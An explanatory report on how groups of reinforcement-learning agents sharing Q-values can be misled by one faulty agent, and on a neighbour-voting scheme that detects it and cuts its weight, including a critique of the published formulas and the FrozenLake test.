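# Detecting a faulty agent in multi-agent reinforcement learning by a vote of its neighbours on reported values

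## Why can one faulty agent mislead a whole group of learners?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once, and often each sends its running estimates to others over a network. Sharing can make learning faster, but it also lets one agent's errors spread to the estimates of all the rest. Shamsi, Moslemi Haghighi and Marvasti (2019), in *Distributed interference cancellation in multi-agent scenarios*, proposed a defence in which neighbouring agents compare the values they receive and vote on which agent is faulty.

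### Q-learning

At each step the agent is in some state, such as the square of a grid on which a robot stands. It takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s and choosing well from then on. Later rewards count for less because each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that comes two steps later is worth 8.1 now. If there are few states and actions, the agent can keep all its Q-values in a table, called the Q-table.

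Q-learning fills in the table from experience. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the old estimate towards the target, which is the term in brackets. Suppose the robot's current value for "move right" is 4, the move earns a reward of 1, and the best action in the next square has a value of 10. With γ = 0.9 the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. With α = 0.1 the new value is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6. A second identical experience would raise it to 5.14.

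Only part of the target is a reward that the agent has received. The rest comes from another entry in its own table, so an error in one state's values spreads to the states that lead to it. With a single agent, further experience mostly corrects these errors. The Q-values converge to the correct ones if the agent tries every action in every state often enough and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.

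### Learning over a network

One agent gathers experience slowly because it can try only one action at a time, but several agents can gather it in parallel and pool what they find. They could send everything to a central computer, but Kar, Moura and Poor (*QD-Learning*, 2012) point out that limited energy and bandwidth may rule this out when the agents are, for instance, sensors spread through a building. Each agent can instead exchange Q-values with its neighbours, the agents it is directly linked to.

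A round of learning has two steps. In the first, each agent updates its own table from its own experience, as above. In the second, it replaces the updated value with a weighted average of that value and the values its neighbours report. The weight of a report is its share in that average, and in the simplest version all the weights are equal. If the robot arrives at 4.6 and two neighbours report 5.0 and 5.4 for the same action in the same state, all three settle on 5.0. Shamsi and colleagues expect the agents to converge faster than they would alone, and expect their tables to merge after many runs of the task into a single one that all of them can use.

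A plain average gives a wrong report as much weight as a right one. If the neighbour that should have sent 5.4 malfunctions and sends 50, the robot's value jumps from 4.6 to 19.9 in a single round. In the next round the robot, though working correctly, passes the inflated value on to its neighbours.

QD-learning, the method of Kar and colleagues, is the usual reference point for this kind of system, partly because it comes with a proof that it works when everyone is honest. It merges the two steps into one update. Kar and colleagues write it for costs, which the agents minimise; in terms of rewards, agent i's update is

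Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) − β · Σⱼ [Qᵢ(s, a) − Qⱼ(s, a)] + α · [rᵢ + γ · max Qᵢ(s′, a′) − Qᵢ(s, a)]

The sum runs over agent i's neighbours j. The term with β, which Kar and colleagues call "consensus", moves the agent's value towards each neighbour's value by an amount proportional to the gap. The term with α, which they call "innovation", is ordinary Q-learning on the agent's own reward rᵢ.

Both weights shrink as the agents visit a state and action more often, but α shrinks faster. On the k-th visit, α is proportional to 1/k^τ₁ and β to 1/k^τ₂, with τ₂ smaller than τ₁. With τ₁ = 1 and τ₂ = 0.4, which the conditions of the proof allow, the ratio of β to α grows about 16-fold by the hundredth visit and about 250-fold by the ten-thousandth. The shrinking α damps the randomness of individual rewards, while β's growing relative weight lets information from across the network mix thoroughly before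 the values settle. Under these conditions, Kar and colleagues prove that every agent's Q-values converge, with probability one, to the correct values for the group as a whole, even if links drop out at random, so long as the network is connected on average. But the proof assumes that the messages that arrive are accurate and that every agent follows the rule.

### Shared and private rewards

Agents have two rather different reasons to share Q-values, and much of the later argument about detection depends on which one applies.

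In some problems all agents have the same reward, so they estimate the same numbers, and each could in principle learn them alone. Communication only reduces the amount of experience each agent needs. Honest agents may disagree early on, when their tables are still mostly guesswork, but the disagreement ought to fade. Shamsi and colleagues expect a single common table, which fits this setting, and they do not discuss any other setting.

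In other problems, each agent has a private reward, and the team wants the policy (the rule for choosing an action in each state) with the best average reward across agents. This is the setting of QD-learning. Kar and colleagues give the example of a building whose thermostat should keep the temperature close to a reference value on average over all the sensors, while each sensor measures the temperature only where it is. The agents have to communicate because none of them can work out the team's average from its own data.

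Private rewards also give honest agents lasting reasons to disagree. Suppose that action L earns agent A a reward of 10 and earns agents B and C nothing, while action R earns A nothing and earns B and C 6 each. The average reward is 3.3 for L and 4 for R, so the team should choose R. Judging by their own rewards alone, A would value L at 10, while B and C would value it at 0. To B and C, an honest report from A could look very much like a faulty agent's. *Towards Resilience for Multi-Agent QD-Learning* (Xie, Mou and Sundaram, 2021) proves that with private rewards some liars cannot be detected at all, as a later section discusses.

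### Kinds of fault

A faulty agent is any agent whose reports or actions are wrong, whatever the cause. The mildest case is random malfunction, where a noisy sensor or a bad connection adds errors to otherwise correct reports. If the errors fall above and below the truth equally often, averaging over many rounds and many neighbours removes much of the error.

Systematic errors are harder to deal with, and the literature classifies faulty agents by whether they can send different values to different neighbours. In *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues call an agent "malicious" if it departs from the rule but sends the same value to every neighbour. This is the natural assumption when agents broadcast by radio, since everyone in range hears the same message. A Byzantine agent can do anything a malicious one can, and can also send different values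 to different neighbours, which is possible when messages travel over separate links. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals who must reach a common decision although some of them may be traitors. Xie and colleagues also assume that a Byzantine agent knows the layout of the network and the private information of every other agent.

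Neither label implies intent. A crashed program that keeps sending its last value to everyone meets the definition of "malicious". The fault may also lie outside the agents. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) studies networks in which every agent follows the protocol but an attacker alters messages on some of the links.

### One agent that never changes its values

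A single faulty agent can defeat QD-learning. Xie and colleagues consider a connected network in which every agent follows the QD-learning update except one, which keeps its Q-values fixed at arbitrary numbers and reports them. Their Proposition 4 shows that every honest agent's Q-values converge, with probability one, to those numbers. The faulty agent sends all its neighbours the same values, so it doesn't need a Byzantine agent's ability to send conflicting messages. It also doesn't need to be a neighbour of every other agent, because its influence spreads through intermediaries. Since it can choose a number for each action in each state, it also determines which action the group learns to rate as best.

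Xie and colleagues use a version of QD-learning in which the agreement weight β stays constant while the learning weight α shrinks towards zero. Their conditions also require that α never exceed β. Only the honest agents' own experience can keep their values near the truth, and α sets the weight of that experience. As learning proceeds, their experience therefore affects their values less and less, while the faulty agent's fixed values keep pulling on them with the same weight β.

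The smallest possible task makes the effect easy to calculate (the example is not from the paper). There is one state and one action, which earns a reward of 1 at every step, and γ is 0.9. The correct Q-value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. Now give an honest agent one neighbour whose value is stuck at 0, as it would be if that neighbour had crashed before it learned anything. The honest agent's value stops moving when the two terms of its update cancel:

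α · (1 + 0.9Q − Q) = β · Q, which gives Q = 1 / (β/α + 0.1)

When the two weights are equal, the honest agent settles at 0.91 instead of 10. It settles at 0.10 when α has fallen to a tenth of β, and at 0.01 when α has fallen to a hundredth. If the neighbour were stuck at 50 instead, the honest agent would settle at 46.4 with equal weights and move closer to 50 as α shrank.

With equal weights, the agent's value settles well below the halfway point between 0 and 10 because of how Q-learning builds up a value. The target is only 1 plus nine-tenths of the agent's current estimate, so the agent reaches 10 by adding small increments to an estimate that is already nearly right. The faulty neighbour lowers that estimate in every round, which also lowers the target. To keep even half of the correct value, the learning weight would have to be ten times the agreement weight.

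Adding more honest agents slows the process but does not change the outcome. Suppose a hundred agents are all linked to one another, with β at about 0.01 so that the weights still add up to one. The 99 honest agents have the same reward and so arrive at the same value. The differences between them are zero, so only the stuck agent pulls on them, and the formula above applies to each of them unchanged. Once learning is negligible, each round of averaging removes 1% of the remaining gap between the honest agents and the stuck one, so the gap takes 69 rounds to halve. In a group of four, with β at 0.25, it more than halves in three rounds.

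The proof by Xie and colleagues covers any connected network and relies on the same asymmetry. Once learning has faded, each round replaces every honest agent's value with a weighted average of values from the round before, so each final value is a weighted average of the starting values. The faulty agent gives itself a weight of one and ignores its neighbours, while honest agents give it some weight, either directly or through other agents. Over enough rounds, all of the weight in the honest agents' averages shifts to the faulty agent. The same thing happens in plain averaging without any learning. LeBlanc and colleagues note from earlier work that a single node can bring a whole network to a value of its choosing by holding its own value constant.

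In the original QD-learning, β also shrinks, but more slowly than α, so the ratio β/α grows without limit. The balance point in the example depends only on this ratio and moves towards the faulty agent's value as the ratio grows, so the same reasoning should apply. The growing ratio lets honest agents agree on the right answer, but it also exposes them to a neighbour that does not adjust its values.

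A constant learning rate avoids the complete takeover that Proposition 4 describes, but one faulty agent can still cause a large error. In the same one-action task, suppose three agents each learn with α = 0.8, a very high rate, and then adopt the plain average of all three values. If one of them is stuck at 0, the other two settle at about 1.4, far below the correct value of 10.

### The same weakness in actor-critic learners

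*Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, 2021) suggests that this problem is not limited to Q-tables and that a frozen report may be hard to spot. The paper studies actor-critic learning, in which each agent has an actor, which is its policy, and a critic, which estimates how much future reward to expect from each state. The critic's estimates are used to judge which changes to the policy are improvements. Agents keep their rewards private, but they exchange and average the parameters of their critics and of a second function that estimates the team's average reward.

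The faulty agent here learns from its own rewards, which it may falsify. It skips the averaging step but otherwise follows the rule, updating its critic and reward estimate and sending the same parameters to all its neighbours. Figura and colleagues prove that, when the estimates are linear functions of fixed features, every honest agent's critic and reward estimate converge to the faulty agent's. The honest actors take their corrections from these estimates, so they improve their policies for the faulty agent's objective instead of the team's. The faulty agent's reports keep changing throughout training, as an honest learner's would, so a check for frozen values would not detect it.

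The simulation has five agents on a six-by-six grid. Each agent loses reward in proportion to its distance from its own target square, and loses more when it collides with others. All five can communicate with one another, and each normally averages all five agents' parameters with equal weight. The grid has about 60 million possible joint states, so the agents use small neural networks instead of the linear functions in the proof. After 200 training episodes without an attack, all five agents reached their targets. When one agent skipped the averaging step, only that agent reached its target, and the other four did far worse than before. This roughly matches the theorem, since the faulty agent's reward does not depend on whether the others reach their targets. It is only one small demonstration, but in it a single faulty agent misled four honest ones even though the network was fully connected.

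In both results, the honest agents go wrong because they keep giving weight to an agent that ignores them. A defence has to change those weights. It can discard the most extreme reports in each round without deciding which agent is faulty, or it can try to identify the faulty agent and give it less weight, as Shamsi and colleagues do.

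## How does the vote work, step by step?

Shamsi and colleagues build the vote into the averaging step. Each agent still learns from its own experience and then averages the values in its neighbourhood, but the vote sets the weights in that average. They describe the rule for a fully connected network, in which every agent is a neighbour of every other, and assume that exactly one agent is broken. They also assume that learning converges to the correct target. They expect the method to extend to more complex cases but don't work any out.

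### Learn first, then average

The order of the two steps comes from signal processing, where it is called "adapt-then-combine". *Diffusion Strategies Outperform Consensus Strategies for Distributed Estimation over Adaptive Networks* (Tu and Sayed, 2012) describes it for a network of sensors that all estimate the same unknown quantities. Each sensor corrects its estimate with its own latest measurement before the averaging, and the weights in the average add up to one.

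QD-learning merges the two steps, so an agent receives its neighbours' newest experience a round later. Tu and Sayed call this older form a consensus strategy. They prove that, for fitting linear models with constant step sizes, adapt-then-combine networks converge faster and end with smaller errors than consensus networks. The proof does not automatically carry over to Q-learning.

Shamsi and colleagues replace the sensor's correction with the ordinary Q-learning update, which gives agent i a temporary value, Q̃ᵢ(s, a). The agent then forms its final value for the round from the temporary values in its neighbourhood:

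Qᵢ(s, a) = Σⱼ cᵢⱼ · Q̃ⱼ(s, a)

Here cᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives to agent j's report. Sayed (2012), in *Diffusion Adaptation over Networks*, suggests interpreting such a weight as how much one node trusts another. In plain averaging, every weight is 1/n, where n is the number of agents in the neighbourhood. The vote changes these weights when one agent looks untrustworthy.

The number n includes agent i itself, a convention Sayed also uses. In a fully connected group of three, every neighbourhood therefore has three members, and each agent averages its own value with the other two. This convention affects the size of a majority and the new weights, and it causes one of the problems with the printed formulas.

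### Naming a suspect

Agent i subtracts its own value Qᵢ from each value Qⱼ reported in its neighbourhood and names the agent with the largest difference. If no difference is above zero, it names nobody. Shamsi and colleagues call the result a "fakeness label"; this report uses the term "accusation".

Agent i also compares its value with itself, so one difference is always zero and the largest is never negative. If no report is higher than its own, the agent names nobody. Otherwise, it accuses the neighbour with the highest report, whether that report is higher than its own by 0.001 or by 10.

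Subtracting the same number from every report does not change their order, so the largest difference always belongs to the highest report, and an agent always accuses whoever sent it. If every agent receives the same reports and one report is strictly the highest, all the other agents accuse its sender, whether or not the report is wrong. They never accuse an agent for reporting too low a value.

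### Exchanging and counting accusations

Each agent sends its neighbours both its Q-value and an accusation. An agent can't choose a suspect until the others' values arrive, so it must send its accusation either in a second message in the same round or with its Q-value in the next round. Shamsi and colleagues do not specify which. Their method gathers evidence over several steps before acting, so a one-round delay probably makes little difference.

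If the network is fully connected and all agents follow the rule and broadcast the same value to everyone, this exchange adds no information, because each agent can work out the others' accusations from the reports it has already seen. The exchange matters when agents see different reports, either because some links are missing or because a faulty agent sends different values to different neighbours.

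Each agent counts the accusations in its neighbourhood, including its own accusation, with no central count. It then finds the agent with the most votes and flags it if those votes exceed half the neighbourhood's size. A neighbourhood of three needs two votes, one of four or five needs three, and one of ten needs six.

Agents that name nobody still count towards the size of the neighbourhood, so an abstention counts against a flag. The formula is clear on this, although in the accompanying text the comparison is with "the total number of votes". If only one of four agents made an accusation, it would be unanimous among the votes cast but short of the three that the formula requires.

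An agent counting votes can flag any agent in the system, including one it has no link to. If some links are missing, its neighbours may agree on a suspect that sends it nothing. The counting agent then has no weight to cut, so the rule changes its weights only if the flagged agent is in its neighbourhood.

### Waiting, then changing the weights

Early in learning, an agent's values depend mostly on its table's initial values and on which actions it happened to try, so the highest report at any one step is largely a matter of chance. Shamsi and colleagues therefore wait for evidence from several steps, for example ten, before changing the weights.

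After that, the flagged agent's weight falls to

(1 − λ) / n

and the weight of every other member of the neighbourhood, including the agent doing the averaging, rises to

(1 + λ/(n − 1)) / n

The flagged agent loses λ/n, and the other n − 1 agents share that amount equally. The weights therefore still add up to one:

[(1 − λ) + (n − 1) · (1 + λ/(n − 1))] / n = [1 − λ + n − 1 + λ] / n = 1

This matters because the average would otherwise shrink or inflate every Q-value it touched, even if all the reports were correct.

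The fraction λ lies strictly between 0 and 1. A value near 0 barely changes the average, and a value near 1 almost removes the flagged agent from it. Shamsi and colleagues used 0.7 and 0.9 in their tests, with groups of three. The formulas give these weights for a few cases:

| Agents in neighbourhood | λ | Weight before | Flagged agent after | Each other agent after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.333 | 0.100 | 0.450 |
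| 3 | 0.9 | 0.333 | 0.033 | 0.483 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.200 | 0.060 | 0.235 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.100 | 0.030 | 0.108 |

The new weights depend only on n and λ, so an agent flagged ten times in a row has the same weight as one flagged once. Shamsi and colleagues give no formula for when the vote flags nobody, but they start from plain averaging, so the weights presumably become equal again. A temporary malfunction would then have no lasting effect on an agent's weight.

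A flagged agent also belongs to its own neighbourhood. If its program still follows the rule, it reduces the weight of its own value and takes most of its next estimate from the others. This is useful when the fault is a noisy sensor, because the group corrects the agent while discounting its value. An agent whose table has frozen, or one that deliberately reports false values, would not apply this part of the rule. In their general discussion of malfunctions, Shamsi and colleagues mention limiting what a flagged node receives, but the formulas for Q-values contain no such limit. They also raise the possibility of an attacker that behaves well until the others trust it.

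### Three agents, one of them broken

Suppose three fully connected agents learn to cross a grid. Agent 1 moves right from some square and earns no reward. Its old value for the move is 0.26, and the best action in the next square has a value of 0.32. The first published test used α = 0.8 and γ = 0.97. With those settings, agent 1's temporary value for the move is 0.2 × 0.26 + 0.8 × 0.97 × 0.32, or about 0.30. For the same square and move, agent 2 reports 0.35 and agent 3, which is broken, reports 0.90.

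| Agent | Its value | Differences from the other two | Accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | Agent 2: +0.05; agent 3: +0.60 | Agent 3 |
| 2 | 0.35 | Agent 1: −0.05; agent 3: +0.55 | Agent 3 |
| 3 | 0.90 | Agent 1: −0.60; agent 2: −0.55 | Nobody |

Agent 3 receives two votes, which is more than half the neighbourhood (1.5). All three agents count the same accusations, so they all flag agent 3. If this pattern persists over the waiting period and λ is 0.7, agent 3's weight drops from one third to 0.10 and the other two weights rise to 0.45 each.

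With the new weights, the result is 0.45 × 0.30 + 0.45 × 0.35 + 0.10 × 0.90, or about 0.38, compared with 0.52 under plain averaging. The two working agents alone would have averaged 0.325, so the vote removes 70% of the error that agent 3 causes in this round. The rest recurs every round while agent 3 keeps reporting 0.90.

### Who has how many votes?

The example goes smoothly partly because it includes unstated fixes for several problems in the published description. Some are misprints. In the formula for the weighted average, the reported value has the wrong subscript, and the line that raises the other members' weights uses the flagged agent's symbol instead of theirs. The general algorithm also puts learning and averaging inside the same loop over agents, so agent 1 would average values that agent 2 had not yet computed. These errors have obvious corrections, but other problems affect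 which agents get flagged.

One of them is in how agent i counts the votes against a suspect. It adds its own accusation to the labels of everyone in its neighbourhood. Agent i belongs to that neighbourhood, so the rule, read literally, counts its accusation twice. In a group of three, a lone accuser would then count two votes, pass the threshold of 1.5 and flag the suspect. The other two agents would count only one vote against the suspect and flag nobody.

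This can happen even if no agent lies about its accusations. Suppose the three reports are 0.30, 0.90 and 0.90. The agent that reported 0.30 accuses one of the other two (the formula doesn't specify which). Those two accuse nobody, because neither sees a report higher than its own. Under the literal formula, only the accuser changes its weights. Dropping either copy of its accusation gives each agent one vote, and nobody is flagged.

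The formula also mixes labels from different stages of the procedure. Shamsi and colleagues write the initial accusation as f⁰ and the outcome of the vote as f. The count uses f⁰ for agent i's own term but f for the labels summed over its neighbourhood. The paper defines those labels only as "Fakeness labels from nearby agents", which could mean either stage. Taken literally, the formula adds the agent's new accusation to its neighbourhood's earlier verdicts. That would at least explain the extra term, because an agent's new accusation and its previous verdict are separate pieces of information.

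If agents voted using earlier verdicts, the process could never start. At first no agent has reached a verdict, so a suspect can receive at most one vote, from the agent doing the counting. One vote is not a majority in any neighbourhood with two or more members, so nobody is flagged and the next round also begins with no verdicts. If some verdicts did enter the system, they could persist without any current accusations. For example, three agents that had flagged agent 3 would supply three votes against it in every later round, even if it had recovered and nobody was still accusing it. The sum makes sense only if the neighbours' labels are accusations too.

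A vote can work in two stages if the rule keeps them separate. *A New Method for Node Fault Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks* (Jiang, 2009) refines an earlier scheme by Jinran Chen in which neighbouring sensors test one another. Two sensors fail their mutual test if their readings differ by more than a set threshold, or if the difference changes too much from one moment to the next. A sensor that fails with at least half its neighbours gets the provisional label "possibly faulty", and the others get "possibly normal". The final verdict counts only a sensor's tests with possibly normal neighbours. The sensor is judged normal if it fails fewer than half of those tests. If it has no such neighbours, its provisional label becomes final.

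For example, suppose four sensors, all neighbours of one another, steadily read 0.30, 0.32, 0.35 and 0.90, and the threshold is 0.1. Each of the first three fails one of its three tests and is labelled possibly normal, while the sensor at 0.90 fails all three. The final stage passes the first three because their readings agree with one another, and fails the fourth. The method can also label several sensors faulty at once, because it assesses each one separately instead of looking for the single worst.

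Jiang's rule can fail in small groups. If the sensor at 0.32 is missing, the readings are the same as the values in the three-agent example. The sensors at 0.30 and 0.35 each fail one of their two tests, which is half, so both become possibly faulty, as does the sensor at 0.90. No possibly normal neighbours remain, and the final verdict is that all three are faulty. The rule of Shamsi and colleagues gets this case right because each agent names only one suspect, and the two working agents name the same one.

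### How does the evidence add up over ten steps?

Shamsi and colleagues do not specify how to combine the evidence from ten steps. A group could vote at each step and cut an agent's weight if it flagged that agent in most of them, or it could pool all the accusations and vote once at the end. In a fully connected group of three, an agent that reports the highest value at a step normally receives two accusations. If the group counts flags, being highest in six of the ten steps is enough. If it pools accusations, those six steps give only 12 of a possible 30 votes. The agent would have to be highest in eight steps to collect 16 votes and pass the majority threshold of 15.

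An agent could also average the differences in value before making an accusation, which would give large errors more influence. Suppose a neighbour's value is 0.1 below the agent's own for nine steps and 1.0 above it for one. The average difference is +0.01, so the agent could accuse the neighbour because of that single step. Counting accusations step by step would treat the spike as one event out of ten.

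It is also unclear whether the wait happens only once, at the start of learning, or before every change of weights. The stated reason, that early learning is random, would justify a single wait. The aim of judging which agents behaved badly over those steps fits either version. If the wait repeats, the windows could overlap, with the group looking back at every step over the latest ten.

### One entry or the whole table?

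It is also unclear which values the agents compare. Part of the text describes agents sharing and averaging Q-tables, which suggests that they compare whole tables. *Expertness Based Cooperative Q-Learning* (Nili Ahmadabadi and Asadpour, 2002) gives an example of sharing whole tables. Its simulated hunters learn separately to catch a prey. After every 50 trials, counted across all the hunters, each hunter collects the others' tables and replaces its own with a weighted average. Each hunter's entire table gets one weight, which depends on that hunter's "expertness". The paper measures expertness in several ways, such as adding up the rewards and punishments the hunter has received so far.

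The accusation rule of Shamsi and colleagues requires a single difference between two agents. A table for an eight-by-eight grid with four possible moves has 256 entries, and the differences could be positive for some entries and negative for others. The agents might add up the differences, use only the largest, or count how many exceed zero, and they could accuse different agents depending on the method. Shamsi and colleagues do not specify how to combine the differences. Their formulas place the vote inside the step that averages the value of one state and one action, Q(s, a), so the more plausible reading is that agents compare only that entry.

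This reading still leaves open which entry the agents should compare. In the published test, agents start at different places on the grid, so agent 1 may have just moved right from one square while agent 2 moved down from another. If each agent based its accusation on its own latest move, agent 1 would count accusations about unrelated entries. For the votes to be about the same entry, all the agents have to compare their values for the one that agent 1 is about to average. An agent that has not just updated that entry can report the value stored in its table. The group therefore holds a separate vote for each agent's move.

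### A difference or a distance?

In the general part of their paper, Shamsi and colleagues propose weights based on the "distance" between an agent's estimate and each neighbour's. A distance treats reports above and below the agent's own estimate alike, whereas the accusation formula counts only those above it. They do not explain the change. Both versions flag the same agent in the three-agent example. With distances, agent 3 would accuse agent 1, the agent farthest from it, but agents 1 and 2 would still outvote it.

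They use distances in the paper's other application, diffusion LMS. Least mean squares (LMS) is a standard way to fit a linear model to a stream of noisy measurements, and in the diffusion version a network of nodes shares the work. This application has no vote. Each node sets its own weights by dividing its distance from every neighbour by a scale ζ, raising the result to a power e, and passing it through an exponential function. Setting e to zero gives equal weights, and a very large e gives an all-or-nothing decision with a cut-off at distance ζ. The scale ζ, which they relate to the level of measurement noise, therefore acts much like a margin, and the accusation rule has no equivalent.

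The printed formula for these weights also appears to lack a minus sign in the exponent. With the values from the example, ζ = 0.2 and e = 2, agent 1 would give more than 99.9% of the weight to the broken agent's 0.90 under the printed formula, which defeats the purpose of the method. With the minus sign, agent 1 would give that report less than 0.01% and divide the rest almost evenly between its own value and agent 2's.

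The LMS version also uses its waiting period differently. Shamsi and colleagues warn that when nodes learn slowly, their estimates may be so close together that the distances between them are misleading. They therefore let each node learn from its own data ten times before it shares anything, so that good and bad estimates have time to separate. In the vote, the ten steps are used to collect evidence. The same warning seems to apply even more strongly to the vote, since even a tiny difference there produces an accusation.

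Two years later, the journal article *A flexible approach to interference cancellation in distributed sensor networks* (Shamsi, 2021) continued with the distance approach. Its abstract describes weights that follow the momentary performance of neighbouring nodes and reports an application to diffusion LMS. The abstract does not mention reinforcement learning or a vote.

### The version used from here on

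From here on, "the vote" means the 2019 rule, read as follows. All members of a neighbourhood compare their values for the current state and action, which is the entry that the agent doing the averaging has just updated. Each member has one vote and names the agent with the highest report, or nobody if no report exceeds its own. If more than half the neighbourhood names the same agent, that agent is flagged and the weights change as in the formulas above. This reading keeps the one-sided comparison and the margin of zero because both are explicit in the formula. It leaves open how to combine ten steps.

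## Did detection improve learning in the published test?

Shamsi and colleagues tested the vote on three agents, one of them faulty, crossing a grid. In all three settings they tried, the group reached the goal 16 to 31 percentage points more often with detection than without it. These gains are large, but the published account is one paragraph and a table, and it omits most of the information needed to attribute them to the vote.

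### The game

The test used an 8×8 grid from OpenAI Gym, a collection of practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Shamsi and colleagues call the task "SnowFlake", presumably meaning FrozenLake. According to the Gym wiki's *FrozenLake v0*, the player must cross a frozen lake to a goal without falling into a hole. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0.

According to the Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake*, the manual page for the version in Gym's successor, the player normally starts in the top left corner and the goal is in the bottom right. The standard 8×8 map has ten holes. An attempt, called an episode, ends when the player reaches the goal, falls into a hole or runs out of moves. By default the ice is slippery, so the player moves in the chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slides to one side or the other.

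Shamsi and colleagues changed the game so that the agents started in different places. They don't specify the places or whether the ice was slippery.

### The results

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate α | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Cut in a flagged agent's weight, λ | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Episodes | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Maximum moves per episode | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
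| Success with detection | 84% | 78% | 71% |
| Success without detection | 53% | 59% | 55% |
| Gain in percentage points | 31 | 19 | 16 |

The discount factor was 0.97 in every case. The agents began by choosing all their moves at random and gradually reduced the share of random moves to one in a thousand.

Shamsi and colleagues describe the comparison method as "the classical approach in which we ignore the impaired agents". They most likely mean that the group averages its values as if no agent were broken. The literal meaning would be that the group leaves the broken agent out of the average, which would be a much harder method to beat.

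Cases 1 and 3 differ only in the learning rate. When it was lowered from 0.8 to 0.7, success fell 13 points with detection and rose 2 points without it. The 13-point drop is surprisingly large for such a small change, and is almost as large as the whole gain in case 3. The learning rate may have caused this drop, or results may vary a lot from one training run to the next. Case 2 changes three settings at once, so it can't show whether the stronger cut in weight helped.

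### What counts as success?

The group succeeded if any one of its agents reached the goal, so the group's success rates look better than the agents' individual performance. If three agents each had an independent 46% chance of reaching the goal, at least one would reach it 84% of the time. For a group rate of 53%, each would need only a 22% chance. The real agents' chances were neither independent nor equal, because they shared values and started in different places. An agent that started close to the goal could have accounted for much of the group's success. It is also unclear whether the group succeeded if only the broken agent arrived.

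Even 84% is well below what is possible on the standard map, because the top row and the right-hand column have no holes. An agent in the top row can keep choosing "up", which either leaves it in place or slides it sideways, until it reaches the right-hand column. Choosing "right" there works the same way. From the usual starting corner, this route takes 168 moves on average and almost certainly no more than 1,000.

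Gym limits this map to 200 moves. ZhiqingXiao (2021), in *FrozenLake*, a correction to Gym's code, calculated that the best possible policy succeeds about 91% of the time within that limit. Shamsi and colleagues set maximums of 1,000 and 10,000 moves, which would have had an effect only if they had removed Gym's limit, and they don't mention doing so. With or without that limit, a single well-trained agent starting from the usual corner could have beaten the group of three.

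### What the test leaves out

The largest omission is that Shamsi and colleagues don't say what kind of fault the broken agent had. It might have reported random numbers, a frozen table or inflated values, and the result of the vote depends on which. Correct Q-values in this game lie between 0 and 1. An agent that crashed before learning anything, and so had a table full of zeros, would never report the highest value, so no honest agent would accuse it. If Shamsi and colleagues ran the rule as printed, their broken agent must have reported values that were often too high.

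The paper states that the broken agent "is detected correctly" but gives no detection rate. It also doesn't report how many steps detection took or how often the vote flagged an honest agent. A success rate can't replace these figures, because a group might do well despite many false flags.

The paper doesn't give the number of training runs behind each percentage, or any measure of how much the runs differed. The number of runs matters much more than the number of episodes. With a million episodes, the error from counting successes is negligible, but all the episodes in a run depend on the same early luck. In *Frozenlake benchmark*, a tutorial on the same game, Pierré trained an agent 20 times on each map to allow for chance. Pierré also points out that an agent that never reaches the goal has no reward to learn from. An early lucky crossing could therefore affect the rest of the run, particularly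 if the agents soon stop exploring.

If each percentage came from a single run and detection made no difference, detection would still come out ahead in all three comparisons one time in eight. The size of the gains makes luck less likely than that, but we can't calculate how much less without the spread between runs.

The published test should also have included a group with no broken agent. The vote can flag an agent even then, so it may hinder learning in a healthy group, and we can't tell from the test by how much. A second useful comparison would be a group that doesn't share at all. Without detection, the two working agents gave a third of the weight to a broken one, and they might have done better on their own. If so, detection could have undone some of the harm from sharing without making sharing worthwhile.

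### The companion test with noisy sensors

The same paper includes a better-documented experiment on distributed estimation, using the diffusion LMS method from the previous section. Each node in a network estimates the same list of 100 unknown numbers, about half of which are zero. One node's measurements are noisier than the others' by a factor of either 10 or about 3.

Shamsi and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations. The cleanest comparison uses ten fully connected nodes, first with equal weights and then with weights that depend on distance. They also tried sparser networks, one of 50 nodes with about five neighbours each and one of 100 nodes with about twenty. They plot the average squared error over time and report that the distance weights excluded the noisy node from the average and clearly reduced the error in both dense and sparse networks. The noisy node still received the others'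 estimates, so its own estimate followed theirs, with visible fluctuations.

The nodes use the distance weights described earlier, with scale ζ and power e, instead of a vote. With e = 8, the setting for the ten-node network, the weight falls sharply around ζ. A neighbour at a distance of 0.8ζ gets 85% of the weight the node gives itself, and one at 1.2ζ gets about 1%. With e = 2, the setting for the 50-node network, the same two neighbours would get 53% and 24%.

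These figures include the minus sign that the printed formula appears to lack, so the weights fall with distance. *Resilient Distributed Diffusion in Networks With Adversaries* (Li, Abbas and Koutsoukos, 2020) describes standard distance weights for diffusion LMS, which also fall as the squared distance grows. The printed learning step has a second sign error. It subtracts the correction that the standard step in that paper adds, which would move each estimate away from the truth. Both errors are almost certainly misprints, since a simulation with either one could hardly have produced the reported results.

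The scale ζ has to suit the noise level. Li and colleagues approximate the long-run squared error of a node that learns alone as half the step size times the number of unknowns times the noise variance. With the ten-node test's settings, a normal node would end up about 0.009 from the truth. Two normal nodes would then be about 0.013 apart, while a normal node and the noisy one would be 0.03 or 0.09 apart, depending on how noisy it was. Shamsi and colleagues set ζ to 0.015, just above the distance between normal nodes. Sharing changes the exact distances, but the calculation suggests why this value worked. It also suggests that choosing ζ requires knowing roughly how noisy a normal node is.

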